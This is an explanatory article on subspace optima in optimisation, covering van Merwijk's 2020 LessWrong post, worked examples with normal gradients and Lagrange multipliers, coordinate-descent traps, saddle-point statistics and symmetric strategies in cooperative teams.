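# Subspace optima: when the best point of a restricted search is not the best point overall

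## What a subspace optimum is

In optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with finding the highest or lowest value of a function, a subspace optimum is the best point among those a search covered, when a better point exists outside them. Suppose a baker tries every oven temperature but always bakes for forty minutes. The baker will find the best temperature for a forty-minute loaf. If fifty minutes at some other temperature would make better bread, the baker has reached a subspace optimum, and will never find the better loaf by changing only the temperature.

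The *objective* is the function that someone wants to maximise, here the quality of the bread. The *full space* contains every point one could choose (every pairing of a temperature with a baking time), and the *restricted set* is the part of it that the search covers. A *global optimum* is a point with the highest value in the full space. A *local optimum* is at least as good as every nearby point in the full space, though a distant point may be better. For example, the top of a foothill is a local optimum of height. The *gradient* is the vector of the objective's slopes, one for each variable. It points in the direction of steepest increase and is zero at a smooth peak.

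Now write f for the objective, X for the full space and S for the restricted set. A point s in S is a subspace optimum if

- f(s) ≥ f(t) for every t in S, and
- f(z) > f(s) for at least one z in X outside S.

A weaker notion is the *restricted local optimum*, a point s in S such that, for some distance ε > 0, f(s) ≥ f(t) for every t in S closer to s than ε. A search that compares only neighbouring options can establish only that a point is a restricted local optimum.

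"Subspace" has a looser meaning here than in linear algebra, where it means a line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue through the origin. S can be a curve, a grid, or a list of strategies that share some property. Unlike the definition of a local optimum, the definition of a subspace optimum doesn't require a notion of distance, so it applies even where "nearby" has no clear meaning.

### A worked example

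Take the objective

f(x, y) = 10 − (x − 3)² − (y − x)²

which subtracts one penalty when x differs from 3 and another when y differs from x. Someone who varies x and leaves y at 0 is searching the line y = 0, where the objective reduces to 10 − (x − 3)² − x². Its slope, −2(x − 3) − 2x, vanishes at x = 1.5, and the value there is 5.5. Checks on either side confirm the result, since x = 1.4 and x = 1.6 both give 5.48. From inside the line this looks exactly like a peak.

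The slope in the y direction at that point is 2(x − y) = 3. Raising y from 0 to 0.1 while holding x fixed increases the value from 5.5 to 5.79. So (1.5, 0) is a subspace optimum but not a local optimum, because a tiny step in the positive y direction, which the search never tried, improves the value.

The global optimum is (3, 3), with value 10. The restricted search got x wrong as well as y, even though x was the one variable it tuned. The second penalty depends on both variables, so fixing y at 0 moves the best x from 3 to 1.5. Someone who then discovers y but keeps x at 1.5 can reach only (1.5, 1.5), where the objective is 7.75. This gains half of the available improvement, and the rest requires tuning x again. If the second penalty had been (y − 3)² instead, the search along y = 0 would have found x = 3, and only y would have needed correcting.

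A search over a function of one variable with two peaks can get stuck on the lower peak even though no variable has been overlooked. Let g(x) be the larger of 4 − x² and 9 − (x − 5)². It has a peak of height 4 at x = 0 and one of height 9 at x = 5, with a valley of height 0 between them at x = 2. From the lower peak, any move to the left makes things worse, and so does any move to the right shorter than about 2.76. To improve, the searcher has to give up the present solution and try one quite far away.

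The gradient partly distinguishes the two situations. At (1.5, 0) it is (0, 3). Its component along the line is zero, as it must be at any smooth restricted peak. The other component, at right angles to the restricted set, is the *normal gradient*, which the restricted search cannot follow. If the normal gradient is not zero, a small step off the line in its direction will improve the objective, provided the full space allows that step. If it is zero, the gradient alone does not determine whether leaving the line would help. For example, the function −x² + y² has a zero gradient at (0, 0), its best point along y = 0, but it rises as y moves away from zero in either direction. A point like this, from which the objective rises in some directions and falls in others, is a *saddle point*.

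The table lists every combination of the three properties that a point in the restricted set can have. The search runs along y = 0 except in the example marked otherwise.

| Best in the restricted set | Local optimum | Global optimum | Subspace optimum | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | no | (3, 3) in f, with the search along y = 3 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | (0, 0) in g(y) − x² |
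| yes | no | no | yes | (1.5, 0) in f |
| no | yes | no | no | (0, 0) in g(x) − y² |
| no | no | no | no | (0, 0) in f |

The three missing combinations are impossible because a global optimum in the restricted set is also the best point of that set and a local optimum. A subspace optimum may or may not be a local optimum. In g(y) − x², the searcher has overlooked y, but small changes in y would not help, because the better peak is five units away across a valley.

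### The 2020 post

The term "subspace optimum" comes from *Subspace optima*, a short post by Chris van Merwijk published on 15 May 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Van Merwijk observed that "local optimum" had passed from mathematics into ordinary speech and proposed that "subspace optimum" should do the same.

The practical argument for the new term is that it prompts people to look for different improvements. Asking "am I in a local optimum?" leads someone to consider a quite different plan, such as dropping the current project for another, while asking "am I in a subspace optimum?" leads them to consider aspects of the current project that have never varied, where even a slight change might help. Van Merwijk also had the impression that people who say "local optimum" in conversation somewhat often mean a subspace optimum. The post gives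 no cases or counts to support this, but it is easy to believe, because "We're stuck in a local optimum" is a common thing to say about a team that has polished one part of its work and ignored the rest.

In a closing remark for theorists, van Merwijk also defines a *local subspace optimum*, a point from which one can improve by temporarily moving along a new dimension and returning to the same subspace at a better point. For example, a walker on a straight path with a pit ahead can step off the path, go round the pit and rejoin the path higher up.

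The function g gives a numerical version. Let x run from 0 to 5 and y from 0 to 1, and set F(x, y) = (1 − y)·g(x) + y·(4 + x). Along y = 0, F equals g and has the same valley. Along y = 1, it climbs steadily from 4 to 9. A searcher at (0, 0) can move to (0, 1), where the value is still 4, walk up to (5, 1), and return to (5, 0) with a value of 9, without ever going downhill. The start and end points both have y = 0, so someone who saw only those two points would not guess that the route had involved changing y.

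A local subspace optimum is a local optimum of the restricted set from which a detour through the larger space leads to a better point in the same set. The label is awkward because such a point is not the best in the restricted set, so it is not a subspace optimum in the post's main sense. The example f has none on the line y = 0, because that line has a single peak and every detour that returns to it ends at 5.5 or lower. One reader asked whether the term was established enough to avoid confusion with "a local optimum in a subspace", and was told that van Merwijk had made it up on the spot. People have run experiments on whether such detours help in practice.

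### What readers made of it

The post drew a small, friendly response. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists it with 61 points, seven comments and one review. That review qualified it for the final round of LessWrong's retrospective vote on posts from 2020. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, users nominated 400 posts, and the 121 that received at least one review reached that round. One reader had never realized that people might lack the concept and praised the post for naming it, but wanted a concrete everyday story at the start.

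Another had been using production-possibility frontiers and saddle points to explain the same idea. The undated essay *Local Minima, Saddle Points, and Plateaus* also uses saddle points. It advises people who seem stuck to stop pushing along an axis that no longer brings improvement and to try one that still can. It adds that in spaces with very many dimensions, saddle points are exponentially more common than points where no direction leads to improvement. The advice also applies to subspace optima, but the comparison is looser because every slope at a saddle point is zero, whereas at (1.5, 0) the slope in y is 3, so the climb is steep from the start.

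The term appears again in *Ontological Cluelessness* (niplav, 2025), which gives a 30% chance that humanity lacks the basic categories needed to make sense of the cosmos. If the solution is to add new categories to the existing ones, niplav writes, then our present concepts are a subspace optimum. If the solution is to replace the existing categories entirely, the situation looks more like the two-peaked function. Yet earlier in the essay, niplav calls the predicament "a local maximum" in both versions. This is an instance of the habit van Merwijk suspected, even though niplav knew the newer term. The usage is figurative, since nobody has defined an objective over conceptual schemes or a distance between them.

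In the most substantial reply, a commenter suggested that a subspace optimum is partly a local optimum after all, both within the subspace and in the choice of which subspace to search. The commenter mentioned moduli spaces, whose points each stand for a whole geometric object, and this is the right setting for the claim. Each line y = c becomes a single point c, and the height at that point is the best value on the line.

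In the example this is easy to compute. The best point on the line y = c has x = (3 + c)/2, and its value is

v(c) = 10 − (3 − c)²/2.

This gives 5.5 at c = 0, as before, 5.795 at c = 0.1, and 8 at c = 1. The line y = 0 is therefore not a local optimum among lines, since shifting it slightly upward raises the best attainable value. Tilting it also raises the best value, to about 5.97 along y = 0.1x.

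The problem does not depend on this particular function. Suppose s is the best point on its line and no nearby parallel line contains a better one, as the proposal requires. Every point near s lies on one of these lines, so none of them can beat s. That makes s an ordinary local optimum of the full space, which the existing term already covers. The proposal works for the second row of the table but fails for the third, the case that justified a new term. The commenter may have meant that people settle on a set of variables and stay there, which is often true, but staying out of habit does not make their choice a local optimum.

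The same comment mentioned Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising a function under a constraint. In the example, the multiplier for the constraint y = 0 is 3, which is both the slope in y at (1.5, 0) and the rate at which v(c) starts to rise. That link is the starting point for working out how much can be gained by relaxing a restriction.

### Where restrictions come from

Van Merwijk wrote as though the searcher had imposed the restriction and could drop it at will, which is only one of several cases. The mathematics is the same in every case, but the remedy differs.

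Some restrictions go unnoticed because even ordinary tasks involve a huge number of variables. *Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization* (johnswentworth, 2020) gives the examples of a small footbridge and a website. Each has thousands of adjustable features, which for the website include every word, colour and button position. Nobody considers them all, so almost any real solution is probably a subspace optimum in some respect.

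This also weakens the advice to look for new dimensions. On a plane tilted in n dimensions, only one direction leads straight uphill, and the n − 1 directions perpendicular to it are flat. Someone who tries them one at a time uses only about 1/n of their effort well, so in a thousand dimensions about 99.9% is wasted. Commenters pointed out that changing everything a little at once does better, with useful progress proportional to 1/√n. johnswentworth had the same figure in an earlier draft but thought it seldom applied, because outside special cases a trial takes the same effort however far one moves. Building or simulating a changed bridge takes about as much work whether the change is large or small. If one is in a subspace optimum, a better direction may exist, but finding it takes some understanding of the problem, such as knowing which strut of the bridge fails first.

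Other restrictions come from outside. In the discussion under the same essay, a commenter noted that aircraft designers may have to keep to a layout that has already been extensively vetted, because margins of error are tight. Another example was a component that is the best choice only because everyone else buys it and mass production has made it cheap, although a rival part would be better if it were mass-produced instead. The commenter thought that more slack, meaning spare time and resources, would let people explore the rest of the space. Someone replied that most of these constraints are imposed by a group, and that extra exploring doesn't help until someone removes them.

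The reply seems right, and it shows that the definition does not specify who is choosing. The cheap component may be the global optimum among the options available to a single manufacturer that cannot shift the whole market, yet a subspace optimum for the industry as a whole. In the worked example, if a law of nature held y at 0, then (1.5, 0) would be the best possible point and 5.5 the best possible value. Calling something a subspace optimum always presupposes a full space that somebody could, at least in principle, use.

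Finally, a designer may choose the restriction deliberately. An engineer who commits to a cantilever bridge rules out every suspension bridge but gets a problem small enough to solve. With ten settings per variable, two variables allow a hundred combinations and six allow a million, so leaving variables out can be sensible even when it makes the final result worse. A designer can also restrict others, for instance by requiring every member of a team to follow the same rule. The agents searching within the restriction may then be unaware of the missing dimension, even though the designer knows about it.

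A restriction can change from one kind to another over time. An engineer picks the cantilever for good reasons, a successor has to keep it because it is the only design with a track record, and a few years later nobody on the project remembers that there was a choice.

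## How much a step outside the restricted set can gain

The slope of the objective just outside a restricted set gives a first estimate of how much the restriction lowers the maximum. In the worked example, f(x, y) = 10 − (x − 3)² − (y − x)², keeping y at 0 lowers the maximum by 4.5. How closely could someone estimate this loss using only the slopes and curvatures at the restricted optimum, (1.5, 0)?

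### The gradient at a restricted optimum

Suppose s is the best point of a smooth restricted set, such as a line or a curved surface, and doesn't lie on the set's edge. Along any smooth path through s that stays inside the set, the objective is highest at s, so its slope there is zero. That slope is the part of the gradient that points along the path. Since this holds for every such path, the gradient at s has no component along the set. Any gradient that remains is perpendicular to the set and is called the normal gradient.

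The condition about edges matters. If the search had covered only the part of the line y = 0 with x ≤ 1, it would have stopped at (1, 0), where the gradient is (2, 2). The x-component of that gradient points along the line, past the edge at x = 1.

The normal gradient at the restricted optimum is usually not zero. Suppose we add a term ay to the objective, for some constant a. The term is zero on the line y = 0, so the restricted search still ends at (1.5, 0) with a value of 5.5. But the slope in y at that point changes from 3 to 3 + a, which is zero only if a = −3. If a is drawn at random from any continuous distribution, the probability that it equals −3 is zero. With several omitted variables, the normal gradient is zero only if all of their slopes are zero at once.

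The same trick shows that values inside the restricted set don't determine the normal gradient. Finding it takes at least a small trial step outside the set.

Optimisation researchers have proved more general versions for restrictions that set limits, such as a spending cap. They prove *strict complementarity*, which means that whenever the solution is at a limit, the objective has a nonzero slope pushing against it. According to *kFW* (2020), a paper on an optimisation algorithm, this holds for almost every choice of the linear term in the objective, which is again the random ay. *A Proximal Alternating Direction Method of Multiplier for Linearly Constrained Nonconvex Minimization* (2018) proves that it holds with probability 1 when the problem's data come from a continuous distribution. *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* (2026) covers nested problems, such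 as when a firm chooses its output after a regulator has set a tax. For almost every small perturbation of the inner problem, the property holds at all but a negligible set of outer choices.

Exceptions are easy to construct. One in *kFW* amounts to dividing a total of 1 among n options, with none receiving less than zero, to come as close as possible to a target of 1 + 1/n for the first option and 1/n for each of the others. The best division gives everything to the first option, yet shifting a little to another option does not change the objective to first order. If the total rises slightly above 1, the best division spreads the extra equally, so the number of options in use jumps from one to n.

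"Almost every" also depends on the restriction having no special relation to the objective. If the restriction instead follows a symmetry of the objective, the objective's slopes in directions leading out of the set can cancel to exactly zero.

A *concave* objective is one whose graph never rises above any of its tangent planes. If the normal gradient of such an objective is zero at a smooth restricted optimum, the whole gradient is zero there, so the tangent plane is flat and no other point is higher. In the example, the slope in y at the best point of the line y = c is 3 − c, which is zero only when c = 3, where the line passes through the global optimum.

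### Multipliers and the envelope theorem

Textbooks usually find the normal gradient with a *Lagrange multiplier*. To maximise f subject to y = c, one looks for a point on the line and a number λ such that the gradient of f equals λ times the gradient of y. The gradient of y is (0, 1), so the slope of f must be zero in x and λ in y, where λ is 3 for c = 0.

This is also the rate at which the best value on the line, v(c) = 10 − (3 − c)²/2, starts to rise as c increases from 0. Economists call this rate a shadow price because it is the most anyone should pay per unit for a slight relaxation. Its value depends on the units of the restriction. If y is in metres and the limit is in centimetres, λ is 0.03.

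The two slopes agree even though the slope in y is taken with x fixed at 1.5, while v lets x move to its best value, (3 + c)/2. By the chain rule, the slope of v is the slope in y plus half the slope in x. The slope in x is zero at a restricted optimum, so only the slope in y remains. This is the *envelope theorem*: for a small change in a restriction, adjusting the variables that were already optimal has no first-order effect on the best value.

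For larger changes, the adjustment matters a great deal:

| y | Value with x left at 1.5 | Value with x re-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.79 | 5.795 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 7.75 | 8.875 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 10 |

The last row is troubling because someone who guesses the ideal y on the first try but leaves x unchanged will measure no improvement, and may well conclude that y is unimportant.

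### Bounds on the total gain

The normal gradient gives the initial rate of improvement. How long the improvement lasts depends on the *curvature*, the rate at which the slope falls as one moves. Suppose the full space has no limits and the curvature is between a positive number m and a larger number L at every point and in every direction. A curvature of at least m makes the objective *strongly concave*. Let N be the length of the normal gradient at a restricted optimum s, where the normal gradient is the whole gradient.

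The initial slope from s is at most N in every direction, and the slope falls at a rate of at least m. A move of length t therefore gains at most Nt − mt²/2. This bound is largest at t = N/m, where it equals N²/(2m), so no point beats s by more than that.

For the lower bound, move straight along the normal gradient. The slope starts at N and falls at a rate of at most L, so the gain is at least Nt − Lt²/2. At t = N/L this equals N²/(2L). Together:

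N²/(2L) ≤ total gain ≤ N²/(2m)

Wright (2015) uses the same two inequalities in the survey *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* to prove how fast certain searches converge, applying the lower one to steps in a single variable. The survey is written in terms of minimising.

In the example, N is 3, and the smallest and largest curvatures are 3 − √5 and 3 + √5, or about 0.764 and 5.236. The bounds are about 0.86 and 5.89, and the true gain of 4.5 lies between them. The bounds differ by a factor of L/m, which is almost 7 here. If L were a million times m, they would be too far apart to be of much use.

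Because f is quadratic, the curvature of v, which is 1, gives the exact gain when x can adjust, 9/2 = 4.5. With x fixed, the curvature in y is 2, twice as large, so the gain is half as large, 9/4 = 2.25.

*Subspace optima* says that small changes along a new dimension "might already help". The lower bound shows that they must help if N is not zero, provided they follow the normal gradient and are shorter than 2N/L, about 1.15 in the example. Only the upper bound requires concavity. In the two-peaked example g(y) − x², the normal gradient at (0, 0) is zero, yet crossing the valley gains 5.

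### Searching one variable at a time

An obvious response is to tune every variable in turn while holding the rest fixed. In minimisation, this method is called *coordinate descent*. Each round searches a different line, and the process can stop only at a point that is the best on every axis-parallel line through it.

In the worked example, the search starts at (1.5, 0) and moves y to 1.5, then x to 2.25, then y to 2.25, and so on towards (3, 3). Each move halves the shortfall from the best value, from 4.5 to 2.25 to 1.125. For strongly concave objectives and a random choice of variable, Wright proves that the expected shortfall after each move is at most 1 − m/(nK) times what it was, where n is the number of variables and K is the largest curvature along any one variable. Here K is 4, so the guaranteed factor is about 0.90. The actual average is 0.75, because half of the random choices repeat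 the previous variable and change nothing.

When maximising a smooth concave objective, a point that is best in each variable separately is the global optimum. *Discrete graphical models* (2020) explains why for the equivalent problem of minimising a smooth convex function. If changing any single variable cannot improve the value, the slope in each variable is zero, so the gradient is zero, and a point where the gradient of a convex function is zero is a global minimum.

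The reasoning fails when the objective has kinks. Take

h(x, y) = −|x + y| − 3|x − y|

which is concave, with its peak at (0, 0), where the value is 0, and a sharp ridge along x = y. At (−1, −1) the value is −2. Raising x by a small t shrinks the first penalty by t but adds 3t to the second, for a net loss of 2t. Lowering x loses 4t. Large changes in x also lose, and the same goes for y. But raising both by t leaves the second penalty at zero and gains 2t, and at t = 1 the searcher stands on the peak.

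Each change alone loses 2 per unit, but the two together gain 2 per unit. With a smooth function, they would together lose 4 per unit. Every point on the ridge except the peak can be improved only by changing both variables at once, so a single-variable search stops at the first point of the ridge it reaches.

Whether a search gets trapped at a subspace optimum depends on the choice of variables. Shi, Tu and colleagues (2016), in *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms*, show this by minimising rotated versions of the function |x| + 2|y|. The search gets trapped when the function is rotated by 45 degrees but not when it is rotated by 18 degrees. A little algebra shows that the trap exists for rotations between about 27 and 63 degrees. Similarly, if h is rewritten using u = x + y and w = x − y, it becomes −|u| − 3|w|, and the search reaches the peak in two moves.

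*Convergence of a Block Coordinate Descent Method for Nondifferentiable Minimization* (Tseng, 2001) shows that kinks are harmless when the objective is a smooth function plus separate terms that each involve one variable. A point that is best in each variable then has no direction of initial improvement. The function h has this form when written in u and w, but not in x and y. The proof also covers searches that tune a block of several variables at once.

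The problem also arises in practice. *A simple LAD-LASSO coordinate descent algorithm for interactive browser-based GPU applications* (2025) describes a line of non-optimal points at which a search that changes one coordinate at a time would stop. A method free to move in any direction could continue along the line, but it would have to consider every direction, and one-at-a-time search is meant to avoid that computation.

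Without concavity, even smooth objectives can mislead. A function that Tseng uses to show that convexity in every pair of variables doesn't imply convexity overall becomes, with its sign reversed,

q(x, y, z) = xy − xz − yz − (x² + y² + z²)/2

At (0, 0, 0), q is 0. With z held at 0, q reduces to −(x − y)²/2, which is never positive, and the other two pairs behave similarly. Changing only one or two variables from the origin therefore cannot increase q. But moving all three to (t, t, −t) raises it to 1.5t² for any nonzero t, however small.

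*A Unified Primal Dual Active Set Algorithm for Nonconvex Sparse Recovery* (2013) gives a statistical example in which a model estimates two coefficients from identical columns of data. The model minimizes the fitting error, which depends only on the sum of the coefficients, plus a penalty on large coefficients. When the coefficients are equal and opposite, at the size where the penalty levels off, changing either one alone increases this total. Shrinking both by the same amount lowers it, because the error stays the same and the penalty falls.

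The search may also never settle. Wright describes an example by M. J. D. Powell, a smooth function of three variables. When the variables are tuned in a fixed order, the search cycles forever near six corners of a cube, none of them optimal. Small perturbations destroy the cycle, and Wright expects a random order to escape it within a few steps.

A point that is best in each variable or block can also be seen as a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing alone. In this view, each block has its own player, and all the players share one objective. Xu and Yin, in *A Block Coordinate Descent Method for Regularized Multi-Convex Optimization*, show that under certain assumptions the points their search approaches satisfy the conditions for such an equilibrium. At (−1, −1) in h, the players who control x and y are each doing the best they can given what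 the other does.

### Are stuck points in high dimensions mostly saddles?

For the functions q and g(y) − x², the gradient at the origin is zero, so only the curvature or more distant values can show whether a better point exists. A critical point is a peak only if the objective curves downward in every direction, and a well-known argument holds that with many variables it almost always curves upward in at least one. If each of 20 independent directions were equally likely to curve up or down, about one critical point in a million would be a peak. *Local Minima, Saddle Points, and Plateaus* bases its everyday advice on this reasoning, assuming that each available action is "independent and unique", but tells readers to take it with a large grain of salt.

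Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, did the calculation properly for one kind of random landscape. In a *Gaussian random field*, the heights at any collection of points follow a joint normal distribution, and in their version the correlation between two heights depends only on the distance between the points. They computed the average number of critical points at each height with each proportion of upward-curving and downward-curving directions. (They treat low values as good, but turning such a landscape upside down leaves its statistics unchanged.)

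The curvatures follow a fixed semicircular distribution that shifts as a whole with the height of the point, so they don't behave like independent coin tosses. The higher a critical point, the fewer upward-curving directions it typically has, and above a certain threshold most critical points are peaks. The formulas for this model imply that peaks make up roughly e^(−n) of all critical points in n dimensions, or about two in a billion for n = 20. But most of those peaks lie at or below the threshold, generally at heights where saddle points still outnumber them. So even for this model, the popular summary that peaks are found only close to the best value is too simple.

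Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, applied the argument to neural networks. They suggested that training is slowed mainly by saddle points surrounded by flat regions, which can look like local optima. To test this, they trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken images from the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 collections, and located critical points with Newton's method, which can converge to critical points of any type. The points with worse performance had more directions of escape, as the random-field theory predicts. However, the curvatures did not follow the semicircle exactly, and many were close to zero. This was early evidence from very small networks, and they claimed only qualitative agreement with the theory.

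They also review earlier work on networks whose hidden units compute nearly the same function for part of training. Learning stalls during this phase, then escapes in directions perpendicular to the region where the units match, along which performance curves upward. The stall is very close to a subspace optimum with a zero normal gradient, although nobody restricted the units to match.

The saddle argument has two problems. The first is that it counts critical points, whereas a searcher cares where a climb ends. For example, suppose g, with its sharp valley rounded off, is summed over 20 variables. Each variable has two peaks and a trough, so the sum has 3²⁰ critical points, about 3.5 billion. Only 2²⁰ of them, about a million or 0.03%, are peaks, which fits the argument. Yet practically every climb ends on a peak, and the best peak is hard to reach. If every variable starts at a random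 value between 0 and 5, climbs end at an average height of 140, while the best peak is 180 high and only about one climb in 27,000 reaches it. The argument fails here even though the variables are completely independent.

The second problem is that real objectives have structure that random fields lack. Bray and Dean noticed that simulations of glass-forming materials had found a linear relation between energy and the proportion of downhill directions, while their own theory gives a curved one. They thought the landscape of a real glass might differ from a Gaussian one, or the simulations might have sampled its critical points in a biased way.

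This objection also applies to more recent work. *Expected number density of critical points of smooth Gaussian random fields* (2026) gives explicit formulas for any number of dimensions, whereas Bray and Dean worked in the limit of very many. But the formulas are still for Gaussian fields that are statistically the same in every direction. That assumption is natural in cosmology, which motivated much of this research, but it suits the design of a bridge or a website poorly, because some variables there matter far more than others.

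The saddle argument isn't needed for a typical subspace optimum. If the normal gradient is nonzero, a small enough step along it increases the objective, whatever the rest of the landscape looks like.

### Why proofs don't give a frequency

Every result so far takes the objective and the restricted set as given. Theorems of this kind cannot establish how often restrictions keep real searches from finding much better points, because that depends on how people and programs choose their variables.

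A normal gradient that is almost certainly nonzero may still be negligible. If the slope in y at (1.5, 0) had been 0.01 instead of 3, with the same curvatures, the total gain from freeing y would have been 0.00005. Competent designers make such small gains more likely, because they tend to drop variables that seemed to make little difference in early trials. But early trials can mislead. An engineer who tested the example at y = 0 and y = 3, with x fixed at 1.5, would record 5.5 both times and drop y, missing a gain of 4.5.

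## Symmetric strategies in teams

The normal gradient at a restricted optimum is usually nonzero, but symmetry can make it zero. Suppose swapping x and y does not change the objective, and the search covers only points with x = y. At any such point, the slope in x equals the slope in y, so raising x and lowering y by the same small amount does not change the objective to first order because the two effects cancel.

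### The principle of symmetric criticality

The general rule is the *principle of symmetric criticality*, which Richard Palais formulated in 1979. If a group of symmetries leaves the objective unchanged, a critical point of the objective restricted to symmetric points is also a critical point over the full space.

The proof is short when the space has finitely many dimensions and the symmetries are rotations, reflections or permutations, which preserve lengths and angles. Each symmetry g moves a point x to a point gx with f(gx) = f(x). The restricted set S consists of the points that no symmetry moves. Let s be a critical point within S.

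- For any direction v and small number t, f(s + t·gv) = f(g(s + tv)) = f(s + tv), because gs = s. So the slope at s is the same in the direction gv as in the direction v.
- If the gradient at s is not zero, exactly one direction is steepest. Each g sends it to an equally steep direction, which must be the same one, so no symmetry moves it.
- A direction that no symmetry moves lies along S. But the slope along S is zero in every direction, because s is a critical point there. So the gradient must be zero.

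The earlier argument from a random term ay doesn't apply here, because such a term would generally destroy the symmetry.

The proof relies on the symmetries preserving lengths, and the principle can fail when they don't. For example, the symmetries could slide every point of the plane sideways in proportion to its height, from (x, y) to (x + cy, y), for every number c. Only the points on the line y = 0 stay fixed. The function f(x, y) = y is unchanged by every slide and constant on that line, so every point of the line is critical within it. But f has slope 1 in the y direction, so none of these points is critical in the whole plane. Torre (2010), in *Symmetric Criticality in Classical Field Theory*, reviews the conditions under which the principle holds and describes a case in physics where it fails. In 1969, Stephen Hawking found that imposing certain symmetries on a model universe before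 deriving its equations could give the wrong equations. Teams avoid this problem because swapping their members preserves lengths.

At a smooth symmetric optimum away from any edge, the objective has zero slope in every direction, whether or not a better point lies nearby. A small step off the restricted set can improve the objective only at second or higher order, so halving the step cuts the gain to a quarter or less.

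Curvature within the restricted set also can't show whether a symmetric optimum is an optimum overall. Lamy (2018), in *Bifurcation analysis in a frustrated nematic cell*, studied a liquid crystal between two plates that force its rod-like molecules into perpendicular directions. The objective here is minus the energy. Lamy splits the curvature at a symmetric equilibrium into two parts that don't interact, one for symmetric disturbances and one for symmetry-breaking ones. A state can therefore be stable against every symmetric disturbance but unstable against symmetry-breaking ones. In a narrow cell, the only equilibrium is symmetric. Lamy proves that, near a particular temperature, this equilibrium becomes unstable once the cell is wide enough, and two mirror-image equilibria branch off from it.

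### Two taxis

Subspace optima also occur in teams whose members share a payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two self-driving taxis, Auto and Mobile. One group needs to go home and another to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis choose different destinations and 1 if they choose the same one.

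Let p and q be the probabilities that Auto and Mobile drive to work. The expected payoff is

U(p, q) = 1 + p + q − 2pq.

If both taxis must follow the same strategy, then p = q and the payoff is 1 + 2p − 2p². This is highest at p = 0.5, where each taxi tosses a fair coin and the team earns 1.5 on average. Sending one taxi to each destination would earn 2.

Neither taxi can improve on the coin toss alone. With q = 0.5, the payoff is 1.5 whatever p is. But if Auto raises its probability by e and Mobile lowers its own by e, the payoff becomes

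U(0.5 + e, 0.5 − e) = 1.5 + 2e².

A shift of 0.1 gains only 0.02, while a shift of 0.5 gains the full 0.5. The coin toss is a subspace optimum and a saddle point.

If Auto instead has a permit only for the workplace and Mobile only for the residential area, the payoff is 1 + p − q, which equals 1 for every shared strategy. Raising p by e and lowering q by e now gains 2e, so even a tiny trial would reveal the benefit. With interchangeable taxis, the gain from the same trial could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

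### Why no player can improve alone

The coin toss illustrates a general theorem. A *profile* gives a strategy for every player, and it is symmetric if interchangeable players have the same strategy. Emmons and colleagues prove that when all players receive the same payoff, every locally optimal symmetric profile is a Nash equilibrium. Such a profile is a restricted local optimum because it is compared only with nearby symmetric profiles.

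To see why, suppose that one player could raise the expected payoff by switching to some action. Now suppose that every interchangeable player switches to that action independently with a small probability r, which keeps the profile symmetric. With ten players and r = 0.001, the probability that exactly one player switches is about 0.0099, and the probability that two or more switch is about 0.000045. A single switch raises the payoff on average, by assumption. Several at once might lower it sharply, but they become negligibly rare compared with single switches as r shrinks. The new symmetric profile is therefore better for small enough r, so the original one wasn't locally optimal.

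The theorem rules out any gain from a change by one player, whether large or small. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so if a slight shift towards an action doesn't help, a complete switch doesn't either. Unlike Palais's principle, the theorem also covers profiles at the edge of the space, where some probabilities are 0 or 1 and the gradient need not be zero.

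This means that letting one player learn by itself, the natural way to test whether a shared strategy holds a team back, can miss large gains. At a symmetric optimum, no change by one player improves the team's result, even if two players changing together would improve it a lot. A search that tunes one variable at a time can get stuck in the same way.

The converse of the theorem is false. If each group of passengers needs both taxis, the team earns 1 when the taxis choose the same destination and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is again a Nash equilibrium, but the team then earns 0.5 on average, the lowest payoff of any shared strategy.

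The size of the loss depends on which symmetry the designer imposes. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, each holding food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the butler there and the two at neighbouring corners. A group is worth 2 if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink and 0 if it can get no drink. If all four butlers must use the same strategy, their best strategy is to hold drink with a probability of about 0.59, which gives an expected total of 6.63. If only opposite butlers must match, a restriction the theorem also covers, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which gives the maximum total of 8.

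The players also don't have to face identical situations, as long as each has the same chance of facing any given one. Suppose two robots want a resource that only one can use. Each robot privately has a high need for it, worth 6, or a low need, worth 4, with equal probability. If both are cautious, chance decides who gets it. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it, and if both are, they destroy it. The best shared rule is to be aggressive with probability 1/6 when the need is high and cautious otherwise. With these payoffs, the rule's expected payoff is 5.04. Emmons and colleagues report 4.28, which must be a slip, since two robots that are always cautious average 5. Letting only one designated robot be aggressive whenever its need is high gives 5.25, so sharing a rule loses only about 4% here.

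### When small joint changes help

Emmons and colleagues also show that in a *non-degenerate* game, a locally optimal symmetric profile is locally optimal among all profiles exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that every player always takes one particular action. If the profile is randomized instead, the players can improve by making small changes together that differ from player to player.

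In a mixed equilibrium, all the actions that a player uses have the same expected payoff, because otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. A player can therefore shift probability among them without changing the expected payoff. If the players' choices interact, some combination of these shifts raises the payoff, as it does for the taxis. In a deterministic equilibrium, a player who starts to deviate normally lowers the payoff in proportion to the probability of deviating. Any benefit from two players deviating together is proportional to the product of two small probabilities, which is too small to make up for that loss.

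A game is *degenerate* if ties in one of its equilibria undermine this reasoning. In a deterministic equilibrium, this happens when at least two players are each indifferent between their action and another one. In a mixed equilibrium, it happens when the payoff is the same for every combination of actions the players choose with positive probability.

For example, suppose two players choose among a, b and c. They earn 1 if either picks a, slightly more than 1 if one picks b and the other c, and −10 if both pick b or both pick c. The best shared strategy is always to pick a. Both players are then indifferent, because neither can change the payoff by deviating from a alone. But if one shifts a little probability to b while the other shifts a little to c, the payoff rises. The shared strategy is therefore not locally optimal among all strategy profiles, even though it is deterministic.

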